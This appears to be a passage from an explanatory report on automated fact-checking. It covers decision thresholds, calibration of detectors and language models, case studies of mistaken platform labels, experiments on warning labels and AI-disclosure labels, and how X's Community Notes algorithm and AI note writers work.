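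The same rule is familiar in medicine. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) trace it to Pauker and Kassirer's work, almost 50 years earlier, on when to treat a patient who may not have a disease. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) set out the principle for machine learning, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost.

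Benefits and harms are hard to quantify, so Nixon and colleagues apply the rule in reverse. They start with the probability and calculate (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, which is how many times as large as the harm the benefit must be. In one of their examples, a woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be justified only if failing to treat her were at least about 16 times as harmful as treating her unnecessarily. They thought it was not, so they recommended waiting. Similarly, a post with a 27% probability of being false deserves a warning only if the benefit is at least 2.7 times the harm.

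The next table uses invented figures to show how the threshold changes with the subject and the response. The "political opinion" in it rests on a factual claim, since a pure opinion can't be false.

| Post | Response | Benefit if false (*B*) | Cost if sound (*C*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health hoax | Mild note | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Health hoax | Reduced distribution | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Political opinion | Mild note | 2 | 4 | 67% |
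| Political opinion | Reduced distribution | 4 | 36 | 90% |

A false cure can injure someone, while a reader who sees an unnecessary note under sound health advice can read it and move on, so even a low probability that a post is false can justify a note. Reducing a false post's distribution does more good than adding a note, but the harm from a false alarm increases by more than the benefit does, because readers can't see the mistake and correct for it. For political posts, a false alarm also interferes with legitimate debate, and the benefit of a correct warning is usually smaller.

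The thresholds in the table compare each response with doing nothing. A platform that can add a note should also compare reduced distribution with the note. For the health hoax, the note is worth 11*p* − 1 and reduced distribution is worth 30*p* − 10, so reduced distribution is better only when *p* is above 47%. Between 9% and 47%, the platform should use the note.

The software can also send the post to a person. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives an example in which a wrong automatic action costs as much as ten human reviews. In that case, the software should act alone only when it is more than 90% sure, because below that level the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of one review. Choosing posts for review by how much people would disagree about them is a different policy. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) describes a moderation test in which human disagreement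 was almost unrelated to the risk of a costly decision.

The formula doesn't determine the values of *B* and *C*. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant", and people also dispute who should make that judgement.

### Calibration

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A checker is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the posts it rates as 80% likely to be false are false. Calibration alone does not make a checker useful. One that gave every post in the opening example a 2% probability of being false would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish false posts from sound ones.

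Spitale and Germani checked the calibration of FakeSpotter by grouping 153 test items by their scores, which ranged from 0 to 100. About half the items were false. The last column gives estimates for a base rate of 2%, assuming that false and sound items each kept the same spread of scores.

| Score | Items | False in the test | Estimated false at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | 35 | 9% | 0.2% |
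| 15–34 | 28 | 32% | 0.9% |
| 35–49 | 11 | 36% | 1.1% |
| 50–64 | 18 | 56% | 2.4% |
| 65–79 | 13 | 85% | 10% |
| 80 or above | 48 | 88% | 12% |

The tool labels a text in the top group "very likely misinformation", which was fair in the test. In an ordinary feed, only about one in eight such texts would be false. With the invented costs above, that would justify only a mild note on a health post. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but the drop is far too large for sampling error to explain. A platform therefore has to calibrate a checker on the kind of posts it will examine.

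Language models also tend to overstate their confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average but answered 79% of questions correctly. The gap was larger in a test on scientific claims. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that the confidence stated by Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from its accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. Estimating confidence from the model's internal probabilities and the consistency of its reasoning reduced the gap to 12.9 points.

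Picking the most accurate model does not solve this. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a simple baseline on a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. In temperature scaling, engineers convert a model's probabilities to log-odds and divide them all by one number, which they choose using examples with known answers. In Hu's tests, the best number for one model was 2.7, which turns a stated confidence of 99% into about 85%. For the most overconfident model it was 9, which turns 99% into about 62%. The adjustment cut calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of what it had been. It did not change any of the models' decisions, including the wrong ones, or which items they were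 most confident about.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that, with the 90% threshold, a well-calibrated model had an average loss equivalent to about 0.25 reviews per item. A badly calibrated model's loss was 0.99, almost as much as having a person review everything, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.79.

Image detectors have similar limits. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) adjusted the decision thresholds of nine detectors using labelled examples from the Chameleon benchmark. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 9 percentage points, but no detector reached 68%.

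### Two detectors and a sea worm

In November 2026, a video on X appeared to show a giant worm rising from the sea behind a cruise ship. Lead Stories ran it through two AI detectors for its article *FAKE Video Of Giant Sea Worm Emerging Behind Cruise Ship Is AI-Generated*. Hive Moderation rated it 99.9% likely to contain AI-generated content, and Sightengine 78%. A platform that required 90% to apply a label would label the video if it used Hive Moderation but not if it used Sightengine.

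Taken literally, a score of 99.9% means the detector is wrong about 1 in 1,000 clips with that score, while 78% means it is wrong about 220 in 1,000. Both detectors could still be calibrated, because they may use different evidence and calibration describes groups of clips, not single clips. But confirming an error rate as low as 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clips scored at 99.9%, with no mistakes. Without such a test on recent viral videos, a platform shouldn't treat either score as a probability.

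Lead Stories had evidence besides the scores. The creature resembled a sandworm from the 2021 film *Dune*, and a search found no established news outlet reporting a sea monster near a cruise ship. No real giant sea worms are known, so one could be almost certain the video was fake before running a detector.

The post asked Grok what was coming out of the ocean and whether it would dare to be on the ship, and Grok played along. Few readers were likely to be deceived, so a warning would have had little benefit. A small AI label might still have been worthwhile because it has little downside, but reducing the post's distribution would have been hard to justify.

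### "Made with AI" on real photographs

In May 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts, relying partly on standard signals that editing programs store in image files. Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. According to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*, tests by the photography site PetaPixel showed that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label.

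The software had often detected the signal correctly. The mistake was to treat evidence that someone had used an AI tool as evidence that AI had made the picture. The probability that someone had used a tool could be close to 100% while the probability that AI had made the picture was close to zero, so better detection of the signal would only have produced more wrong labels. A platform has to apply the threshold to the probability that the label is true in the sense readers will understand it.

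Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers content that people made or edited with AI. In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta acknowledged that the original label had surprised many creators. The new wording is accurate for a retouched photograph, so a false alarm does less harm. The label is also less useful, because the same words can appear on a lightly edited portrait and a completely invented scene. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) shows that the problem remained two years later. The Board asked Meta for stronger detection tools, better labelling methods and more information about where media came from.

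### The Notre-Dame fire

YouTube introduced information panels in 2018 to counter conspiracy theories. On 15 April 2019, as Notre-Dame cathedral burned in Paris, a panel with an encyclopedia excerpt about the September 11 attacks appeared under live video from France 24, CBS News and NBC News. Bergen (2019), in *YouTube Served Notre-Dame Livestreams With Text About 9/11 Terrorism Attacks*, reported that YouTube's software had mistaken the smoke for footage from 2001. The company said only that algorithms trigger the panels and "sometimes make the wrong call".

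The panel was a very mild response. It did not call the video false, and its excerpt came from a reputable encyclopedia. But it suggested terrorism under live video of Notre-Dame burning, when early reports from officials pointed to a possible link with renovation work. Axios' *YouTube's bogus Notre Dame-9/11 connection* (2019) observed that a feature meant to combat conspiracy theories had arguably promoted them. The harm from a mistaken note therefore depends on what viewers infer from it, and a platform can't assume it will always be small.

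Nieman Lab (2019) found the same panel under a rocket launch, a stream of study music and film of New York from 1976. Videos promoting September 11 conspiracy theories are presumably a tiny fraction of all videos that show smoke or tall buildings, and this low base rate probably contributed to the errors. The design of the panels made the errors worse. Caulfield pointed out that the panels linked to an article about the attacks instead of one explaining why the conspiracy theories were wrong, so viewers had to guess why the panel was there.

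YouTube disabled the panels on streams of the fire less than an hour after Nieman Lab's writer noticed them. Bassey Etim, who had led content moderation at The New York Times, argued that people should oversee the 100 biggest stories. This makes sense because a review takes the same work whether 100 people or a million are watching, but a false alarm does more harm as the audience grows. A platform should therefore require a higher probability before it lets software act alone on a major live event.

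### When software copies a mistake

Matching software applies one decision to many posts, so it can repeat one mistake many times. The 2022 election narratives that Wack and colleagues studied averaged more than 13,000 posts each. One wrong verdict, matched to every post in a narrative of that size, would produce more than 13,000 false alarms. Even if only 1% of verdicts were wrong, each error could cause a large batch of false alarms, all affecting people discussing the same subject.

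Something similar happened with a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man, although the match led to a removal rather than a fact-check. A user posted the cartoon on Facebook in September 2020. Meta later added it by mistake to a bank of images that break its rules, and in January 2022 its software matched the post to the bank and removed it. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon, and 98% of them won. Yet Meta left it in the bank until the Board took up the case.

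Meta's staff had corrected the decision about 210 times without addressing its source, the banked image. The Board recommended that Meta review any banked image with a high rate of successful appeals and publish error rates for its banks. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it was testing a sweep that uses appeals to find the causes of false alarms.

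A verdict also deserves more review before a platform copies it to many posts. If a second reviewer needs an hour to confirm a verdict that will apply to 13,000 posts, that adds about a quarter of a second per post. Appeals can then catch some of the remaining mistakes, but they would work less well when a platform reduces a post's distribution, because people who don't know about the reduction have no reason to appeal.

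## What warnings do to belief and sharing

Warnings are worth showing only if correct ones do more good than false alarms do harm. Researchers have measured both, mostly by showing people news posts with and without labels and comparing what they believe and would share.

### How much labels help

The main evidence comes from *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024), which pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants viewed a mix of true and false news posts and were randomly assigned to see either no labels or fact-checkers' labels on most of the false ones. The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%.

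"Sharing" here means what people said they would share. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) explains that participants rated the accuracy of headlines in ten of the experiments and how likely they were to share them in the other eleven. Each person judged between 12 and 36 headlines, some favourable to Democrats and some to Republicans. The reductions are relative to the group that saw no labels, so if 40% of people would have believed a headline without a label, a 27.6% reduction leaves about 29% who still do.

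Many people who share false stories distrust fact-checkers, so Martel and Rand also measured trust, with eight questions they had first tested on 1,000 people. Among people at the very bottom of the trust scale, labels still reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%. Reynolds (2024) reports in *Fact checks work* that labels reduced belief by around 20% among the least trusting quarter of participants.

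Martel and Rand suggest that people who distrust fact-checkers may still respond to their labels because they think the fact-checkers choose their targets unfairly but are right about a particular headline. Others may worry about looking foolish if they share something marked false. The second explanation would fit the larger effect on sharing among the most distrustful, but the gap is small and the two figures come from different experiments.

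An older worry was that warnings would backfire and strengthen the beliefs they were meant to correct. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) traces this worry partly to a 2010 study of strong conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Later studies failed to find similar effects.

### Why the effect may be smaller in a feed

Participants in these experiments had to look at every headline and answer a question about it, while someone scrolling through a feed may not notice the label. Accuracy prompts, for instance, had a much smaller effect on Facebook than in surveys. A label may lose less of its effect than a prompt does because it gives readers new information about a specific post, but the effect on a platform is still likely to be smaller than the 24.7% found in these experiments.

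Labels also arrive late. In the 2022 midterms, 79% of posts about fact-checked narratives appeared before the typical first fact-check. If labels had reduced the remaining posts by 24.7%, the total would have fallen by only about 5%. An accurate automated check that takes minutes could therefore prevent more sharing than a more persuasive label that takes four days.

According to Meta's published figures, reported in Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024), at least 53% of people in Europe who are about to share a post on Facebook or Instagram choose not to when a warning tells them that a fact-checker has found it untrue. In Spain the figure is 59%. Maldita.es is itself a fact-checking organisation, and the figures have no comparison group. Some people would have stopped at any pop-up, so the fact-checkers' verdict can't account for the whole 53%. The figures also describe a screen that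 interrupts people, not a label that they can scroll past.

### Wording, source and timing

The earlier review *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) concludes that the size of the benefit depends on how platforms design labels and what they attach them to. Wording is the best-studied part of the design. *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023) summarises several studies in which specific labels such as "rated false" worked better than vaguer ones such as "disputed", which does not tell readers which side has the better evidence.

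*Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an experiment that compared labels on particular headlines with a general warning about misinformation. The general warning reduced belief in false headlines less than the labels did, and it also made people doubt true ones.

According to these findings, "false" is a more effective label than "may be false", but an automated checker should not use it when it estimates only a 70% chance that an item is false. "May be false" is more honest in that case, though it will probably change fewer people's beliefs. Better evidence would let the checker use the stronger label truthfully. Using that label without the evidence makes false alarms more harmful.

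Researchers disagree about whether it matters who issues a warning. According to *Is Explanation the Cure?*, labels credited to fact-checkers, algorithms or other users can have similar effects on belief. But *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which fact-checkers' labels deterred sharing more than labels from the news media, the public or AI. Both findings may be right, because the first concerns belief and the second concerns sharing. Both date from before people routinely asked chatbots to check facts, so attitudes to AI labels may have changed.

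Explanations make a warning slightly more credible. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated how trustworthy they found different fact-checks, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Simple flags from experts scored 0.59 and simple flags from the community 0.57, while community notes that explained why a post was misleading scored 0.63. Biden supporters rated the notes 0.68 and Trump supporters 0.58. These ratings don't measure whether the notes changed anyone's mind, but explanations have the further advantage that readers can spot a bad one.

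A warning can also come before, during or after reading. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* tested all three on false headlines. Some participants had to click through a cover to see the headline, others saw a box directly beneath it, and the rest learned that the story was false only after rating it. The main finding was that warnings "help briefly, but bias returns with time". *Is Explanation the Cure?* reports the same pattern in the few other studies that followed people for longer.

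If a label's effect fades, labeling one post won't protect people who see the claim again elsewhere. That is a good reason to use claim matching, which can label later copies too. Unlike a later correction, a warning that covers a post reaches people before they can share it. But it also makes every reader click to see the post, even when the post is accurate.

### When unlabelled posts seem truer

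A reader who sees warnings on some false posts may assume that someone has checked the others and found them accurate. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect and show that a perfectly rational reader would be subject to it.

A simple version of their model has three quantities. Let *t* be the probability that a reader gives a headline of being true before looking for a label. Let *c* be the probability that fact-checkers have examined it, and *e* the probability that they got it wrong if they did. A true headline escapes a warning with probability 1 − *ce*, and a false one with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *e*). By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief in a headline without a warning should be:

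*t*(1 − *ce*) ÷ [*t*(1 − *ce*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*(1 − *e*))]

The absence of a warning raises a reader's belief in a headline above its starting level, *t*, whenever the reader expects fact-checkers to be right more often than wrong. For example, a reader might start out 50% sure that a headline is true and think fact-checkers make mistakes 5% of the time. Seeing no warning raises that belief to 55% if the reader thinks fact-checkers check a fifth of all headlines, and to 80% if the reader thinks they check four-fifths.

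In the summer of 2017, Pennycook and colleagues showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those six, but the group that saw them also rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than the first group did.

A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a more prominent "FALSE" label and asked about sharing. Again, people became more willing to share unlabelled headlines. According to the study notes in 1Cademy's *The implied truth effect*, this increase was about a third as large as the drop in willingness to share labelled ones. At that ratio, three unlabelled falsehoods would cancel the benefit of one label, and most feeds contain many more than three for every label.

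That calculation is too pessimistic for two reasons. When labels are rare, readers have less reason to think that someone has checked everything else, so the effect on each unlabelled post should be smaller. The effect also raises belief in true headlines, which make up most of the news and which people tend to doubt too much.

The implied truth effect is also harder to find in later work. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* also tested "false" labels, which reduced ratings of the labelled headlines by 0.56 points, but it found no significant spillover onto unlabelled headlines. The study may have missed a small effect, but the evidence for the implied truth effect is still weaker than the evidence for the direct benefit of labels.

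In the second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues showed some participants "TRUE" labels on some of the accurate headlines as well as "FALSE" labels on false ones. This made it clear that nobody had checked the unlabeled headlines, and the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Professional fact-checkers would struggle to do this because they don't have time to confirm accurate stories. Software could do it faster, although a mistaken "TRUE" would presumably do more harm than no label.

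Automation also affects how mistaken readers are to infer that a post without a warning is accurate. If software examines every post, the absence of a warning is evidence that a post is accurate. In a feed where 2% of posts are false, a checker that catches 90% of falsehoods leaves only about 0.2% of the unlabelled posts false. Readers are mistaken when they assume this level of coverage on a platform that checks very few posts.

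### Doubt about accurate news

Warnings could instead make people suspicious of everything. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, depending on their group. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point scale.

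One kind of fact-check focused on the politician or outlet that had made the claim, and the other on the claim itself. The table shows the effect of each, in points on the four-point scale, compared with a control group.

| Country | Focus of the fact-check | Belief in false statements | Doubt about true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Who made the claim | −0.35 | +0.11 |
| United States | The claim | −0.37 | Not significant |
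| Poland | Who made the claim | −0.21 | Not significant |
| Poland | The claim | −0.29 | +0.16 |
| Hong Kong | Either | Not significant | Not significant |

Both kinds of fact-check reduced false beliefs more than they increased doubt about true statements, and in the United States both helped participants tell true from false. The tips and the news coverage generally did worse. News coverage that did not convey how rare misinformation is made Polish participants less able to tell true from false.

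Hoes and colleagues are still worried, because people see far more accurate news than misinformation. In their figures, given in the first row of the table, the fact-check reduced belief in a false statement about 3.3 times as much as it raised doubt about a true one. If a one-point change in either counts equally, that fact-check does more good than harm only where at least 23% of the statements people see are false, which is the case in very few feeds.

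These findings probably don't apply directly to labels. The posts in the experiment were about misinformation in general or about a false claim, and they filled the top of the page. A small label on one post in a hundred gives a reader much less reason to doubt the other 99. When the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later, both the reduction in false beliefs and the extra doubt had gone. The researchers found no general effect on trust in institutions such as journalism and science in any of the three countries.

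*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that general scepticism may be partly an artefact of study design. For example, people may become more suspicious when a study contains an unusual amount of false material. The amount of false material can't fully explain the results of Hoes and colleagues, whose participants rated more true statements than false ones, though the posts they all saw beforehand had made them think about misinformation or bias.

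Researchers on both sides of this argument have links to Meta. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2024) moved the disclosure of Meta's funding from the acknowledgements to the declaration of competing interests. Rand has received gifts from Meta and Google for other work.

### AI verdicts that are wrong or unsure

In most of the label experiments, every label was correct. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some are not. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a fact-check of each headline by ChatGPT 3.5, some saw one written by people, and some could press a button to reveal ChatGPT's. The researchers asked half the participants whether they believed each headline, and the other half whether they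 would share it.

ChatGPT did well on the false headlines but badly on the true ones.

| | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones, but individual verdicts had clearer effects. When ChatGPT labelled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.75 percentage points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points and willingness to share it by 9.77 points. The one clear benefit was that people became 11.09 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT labelled true.

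ChatGPT's expressions of uncertainty may have increased belief because of their wording. Its answers often began by calling the event possible, then stated that ChatGPT had no information about whether it had happened. Readers could easily take that as mild support. Many breaking stories deserve a verdict of "unproven", so an automated checker should word that verdict carefully and state plainly that it has found no evidence for the claim. However, only two false headlines received an unsure verdict, so this result may partly reflect those particular stories.

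The human fact-checks raised belief discernment by 18 points. Almost all of this came from greater belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that accurate checks work than that people reject a check because a machine wrote it. Current chatbots can search the web and handle recent news much better, so they should make fewer of the harmful errors seen here. But the newer accuracy tests give no evidence that wrong verdicts have become less harmful.

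The button is the part of the experiment most like asking Grok about a post. About half the people who had it looked up nearly every headline, and the others looked up only a few. People who saw ChatGPT's verdict on a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not look, even though the verdict was correct. DeVerna and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot show cause and effect. People may have looked up the headlines they already found plausible.

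Help from a chatbot may also weaken people's own judgment over time. Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes an MIT study that followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged headlines paired with images. They were 21% more accurate with a chatbot's help. Once the chatbot was gone, those who had relied on it were worse at spotting misinformation than before. The study was small, so the finding is tentative, but it matters to anyone who expects AI checks to teach readers how to check for themselves.

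### Labels that say "AI-generated"

An AI label describes how somebody made a post, not whether its claims are true, but many readers treat it as a warning about accuracy. Such labels are spreading quickly and are now mandatory for some advertisements in the EU, India, China and New York, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026).

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, labelling headlines as AI-generated made people doubt them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The researchers attribute this to readers assuming that AI had done all the work. The labels had no detectable effect on trust in the news or in journalists.

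The problem also affects pictures. The German science news service idw describes a study in which more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe judged claims accompanied by images. Labels on AI-generated images made false claims less credible, as intended, but also reduced belief in accurate claims. Participants also found false claims with human-made images more credible when other images carried AI labels. This resembles the implied truth effect, with participants taking "not made by AI" to mean "true". This is a serious weakness because many misleading posts use genuine photographs from another time or place.

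In an experiment by Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang with 433 participants, AI labels reduced trust in accurate science posts and increased it in false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Other studies have found that labels make false posts less credible, so the increased trust in false posts needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Labels help when the AI image itself is the deception. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels on misleading AI-generated images reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A drop of 0.25 would move someone in the middle of the range to about the 40th percentile. The labels reduced willingness to share by less (0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations) and had no significant effect on commenting. Many people who saw a label evidently still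 believed the post. *No Easy Fix to Countering AI-Generated Visual Disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2026) compared AI labels, fact-check labels and community notes among 1,018 people in the Netherlands and, as its title indicates, found that none was a simple solution.

The broadest review of this evidence is a 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based research consortium. It covers 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. On average, labels modestly reduced the credibility of AI-generated misinformation, but the effect varied so much between studies that the panel advises against relying on labels alone. Only some of the 60 effects concern labels, because the meta-analysis also covers the influence of the misinformation itself and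 other ways of countering it.

Information given in advance, such as short explanations of how AI produces content and reminders that it makes mistakes, was more reliable. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work with the panel, put its effect at 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*. They add that a badly designed label can do nothing or backfire, and that most of the research comes from controlled experiments in the United States and Western Europe.

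The panel also found that people have become more sceptical of AI-generated pictures and video, while AI-written falsehoods have become more convincing. Valenzuela and Herasimenka take this to mean that people have become harder to fool with images. That is only partly reassuring, because people can grow more suspicious of all pictures without getting better at telling which are real.

People who accept a label can still be influenced by what they have read. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and varied what they told them about who wrote it. Most participants believed the AI label, according to PsyPost, but the message changed their views about as much as it did without the label. That is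 reasonable when the argument is sound, since being written by a machine doesn't make an argument worse. But the label would also offer little protection against an argument built on invented facts.

Fake videos raise a similar difficulty, although experiments on text are only indirect evidence about it. A viewer may accept that a clip of a politician taking a bribe is fake but still suspect that the politician takes bribes. A "Made with AI" label does not address that suspicion, whereas a note saying there is no evidence of any bribe at least gives the viewer a reason to drop it.

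## Notes proposed by people and AI and approved by raters

On X, volunteers called contributors decide whether a context note appears under a post. People write the notes, and since September 2025 AI systems have written them too. The main constraint is now the time contributors have to judge them.

### From proposal to display

Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the system in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users around the world started seeing notes under posts in December 2022. X publishes the code, notes and ratings, but Meta, TikTok and YouTube publish neither code nor data for their versions (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, *Beyond Community Notes*, 2026). Most of the research is therefore about X.

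A note starts as a proposal that only contributors can see. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as good sources or biased language. About once an hour, an algorithm recalculates the notes' scores. If a note scores high enough, X holds it briefly and then displays it to everyone who sees the post. If raters clearly reject it, X marks it "Not Helpful". All other notes stay marked "Needs More Ratings". A note's status can change until two weeks after its creation, when X locks it.

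Contributors judge whether a note is helpful, which often, but not always, matches whether it is true. Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. But contributors can turn down an accurate note because they think the post doesn't need one.

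A note can mislead people even if contributors never approve it. In October 2025, an AI account proposed a note wrongly claiming that a new MSNBC clip of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. According to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), X never displayed the note to the public, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them.

### How the bridging algorithm works

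Under a simple majority vote, the larger political side would decide which notes appear. The bridging algorithm instead favours notes that people rate helpful even though they usually disagree with one another. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, then looks for the values that best fit all the ratings in this model:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

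- **μ** is a baseline for all ratings.
- **The rater intercept** measures how generous a rater usually is.
- **The note intercept** measures how helpful people find the note after the model has accounted for everything else.
- **The rater factor and note factor** place the rater and the note on one scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

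In X's core model, a note must have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass some further checks.

Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and left-leaning raters have a factor of −0.8 while right-leaning raters have a factor of 0.8. Ninety left-leaning raters call a note helpful and ten right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. The model fits these ratings exactly with a note intercept of 0.2 and a note factor of −0.625, so the note fails both conditions despite 90% approval. If 80% of raters on each side approve another note, its intercept is 0.5 and its factor is 0, so it passes with a lower approval rate.

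The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics and infers the scale of viewpoints entirely from contributors' past ratings of notes. Li and Bakker (2026) write in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that on X, negative factors correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive factors to right-leaning ones.

### Why a well-liked note may have to wait

The algorithm also pulls every note intercept towards zero, so that a few friendly ratings cannot put a note on display. Laprevotte works out what this requires. For each rating, subtract μ, the rater intercept and the product of the two factors. What remains is the residual, the part of the rating that the note itself has to explain. A note with *k* ratings reaches an intercept of 0.40 only if:

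mean residual ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97 ÷ *k*)

In effect, every note starts with about nine ratings of zero, and real ratings have to outweigh them.

| Ratings received (*k*) | Mean residual needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.42 |

Five ratings are practically never enough, because the highest possible rating is 1. In the invented example, a "helpful" rating leaves a residual of 0.7 when viewpoint contributes nothing, so even a note that everyone rated helpful would need 12 ratings.

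Oddly, a favourable rating can disqualify a note under this formula. Suppose a note has 50 ratings with a mean residual of 0.475, just above the required 0.472. Another contributor then rates it favourably, but only slightly more so than the model predicted, leaving a residual of 0.2. The mean falls to 0.4696 while the requirement falls only to 0.4704, so the note no longer qualifies.

Notes wait for more ratings because a score based on ten is unreliable, and ten friends could easily coordinate their ratings. The formula describes only the core model. In November 2025 X added a second model that can display notes with fewer ratings. In Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core model, only 59.2% of the notes X had displayed met both main conditions, but the reconstruction matched the original only moderately well.

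### What a displayed note does to a post

Slaughter and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fall by 46% after X attaches a note. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. These effects, measured on real posts, are larger than those of warning labels in survey experiments.

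As with labels, the main limit is timing. Laprevotte cites evidence that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note cuts the remaining fifth by 46%, the total falls by only about 9%. A note that appeared halfway through would cut the total by 23%. Another study led by Chuai examined the introduction of Community Notes as a whole and found only a limited reduction in engagement with misinformation. This is compatible with large effects on individual posts, because most misleading posts never get a visible note and the rest get one late.

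Note coverage can be worst when notes are most needed. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites an analysis of five high-profile accounts that spread false information during the riots after the 2024 Southport attack. The accounts published 1,060 posts at the height of the riots, not all of them necessarily false, and only one received a note. The accounts drew more than 430 million views.

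### AI writers since September 2025

X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. Anyone can build one, but its 50 most recent notes must pass a test for working links and language that is neither abusive nor too opinionated. X then limits how many notes it can write each day based on its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, as a share of its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

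AI note writers choose from posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking something like "@grok is this true?". X tells contributors which notes AI wrote, and only people can rate them.

Three analyses show how quickly AI's share grew. CJR published one by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Purnell (2026) examined seven months of data in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, written for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that opposes European-style rules on content moderation. The third is by Miller and colleagues at SpaceXAI, which runs both Community Notes and its largest AI writer, the Community Writer.

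| Period | AI writers counted | Share of proposed notes | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 (CJR) | Eight accounts | Not given | 5–10% a day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 (Purnell) | 24 accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| 2–29 June 2026 (Miller and colleagues) | Community Writer only | 41% | 52% |

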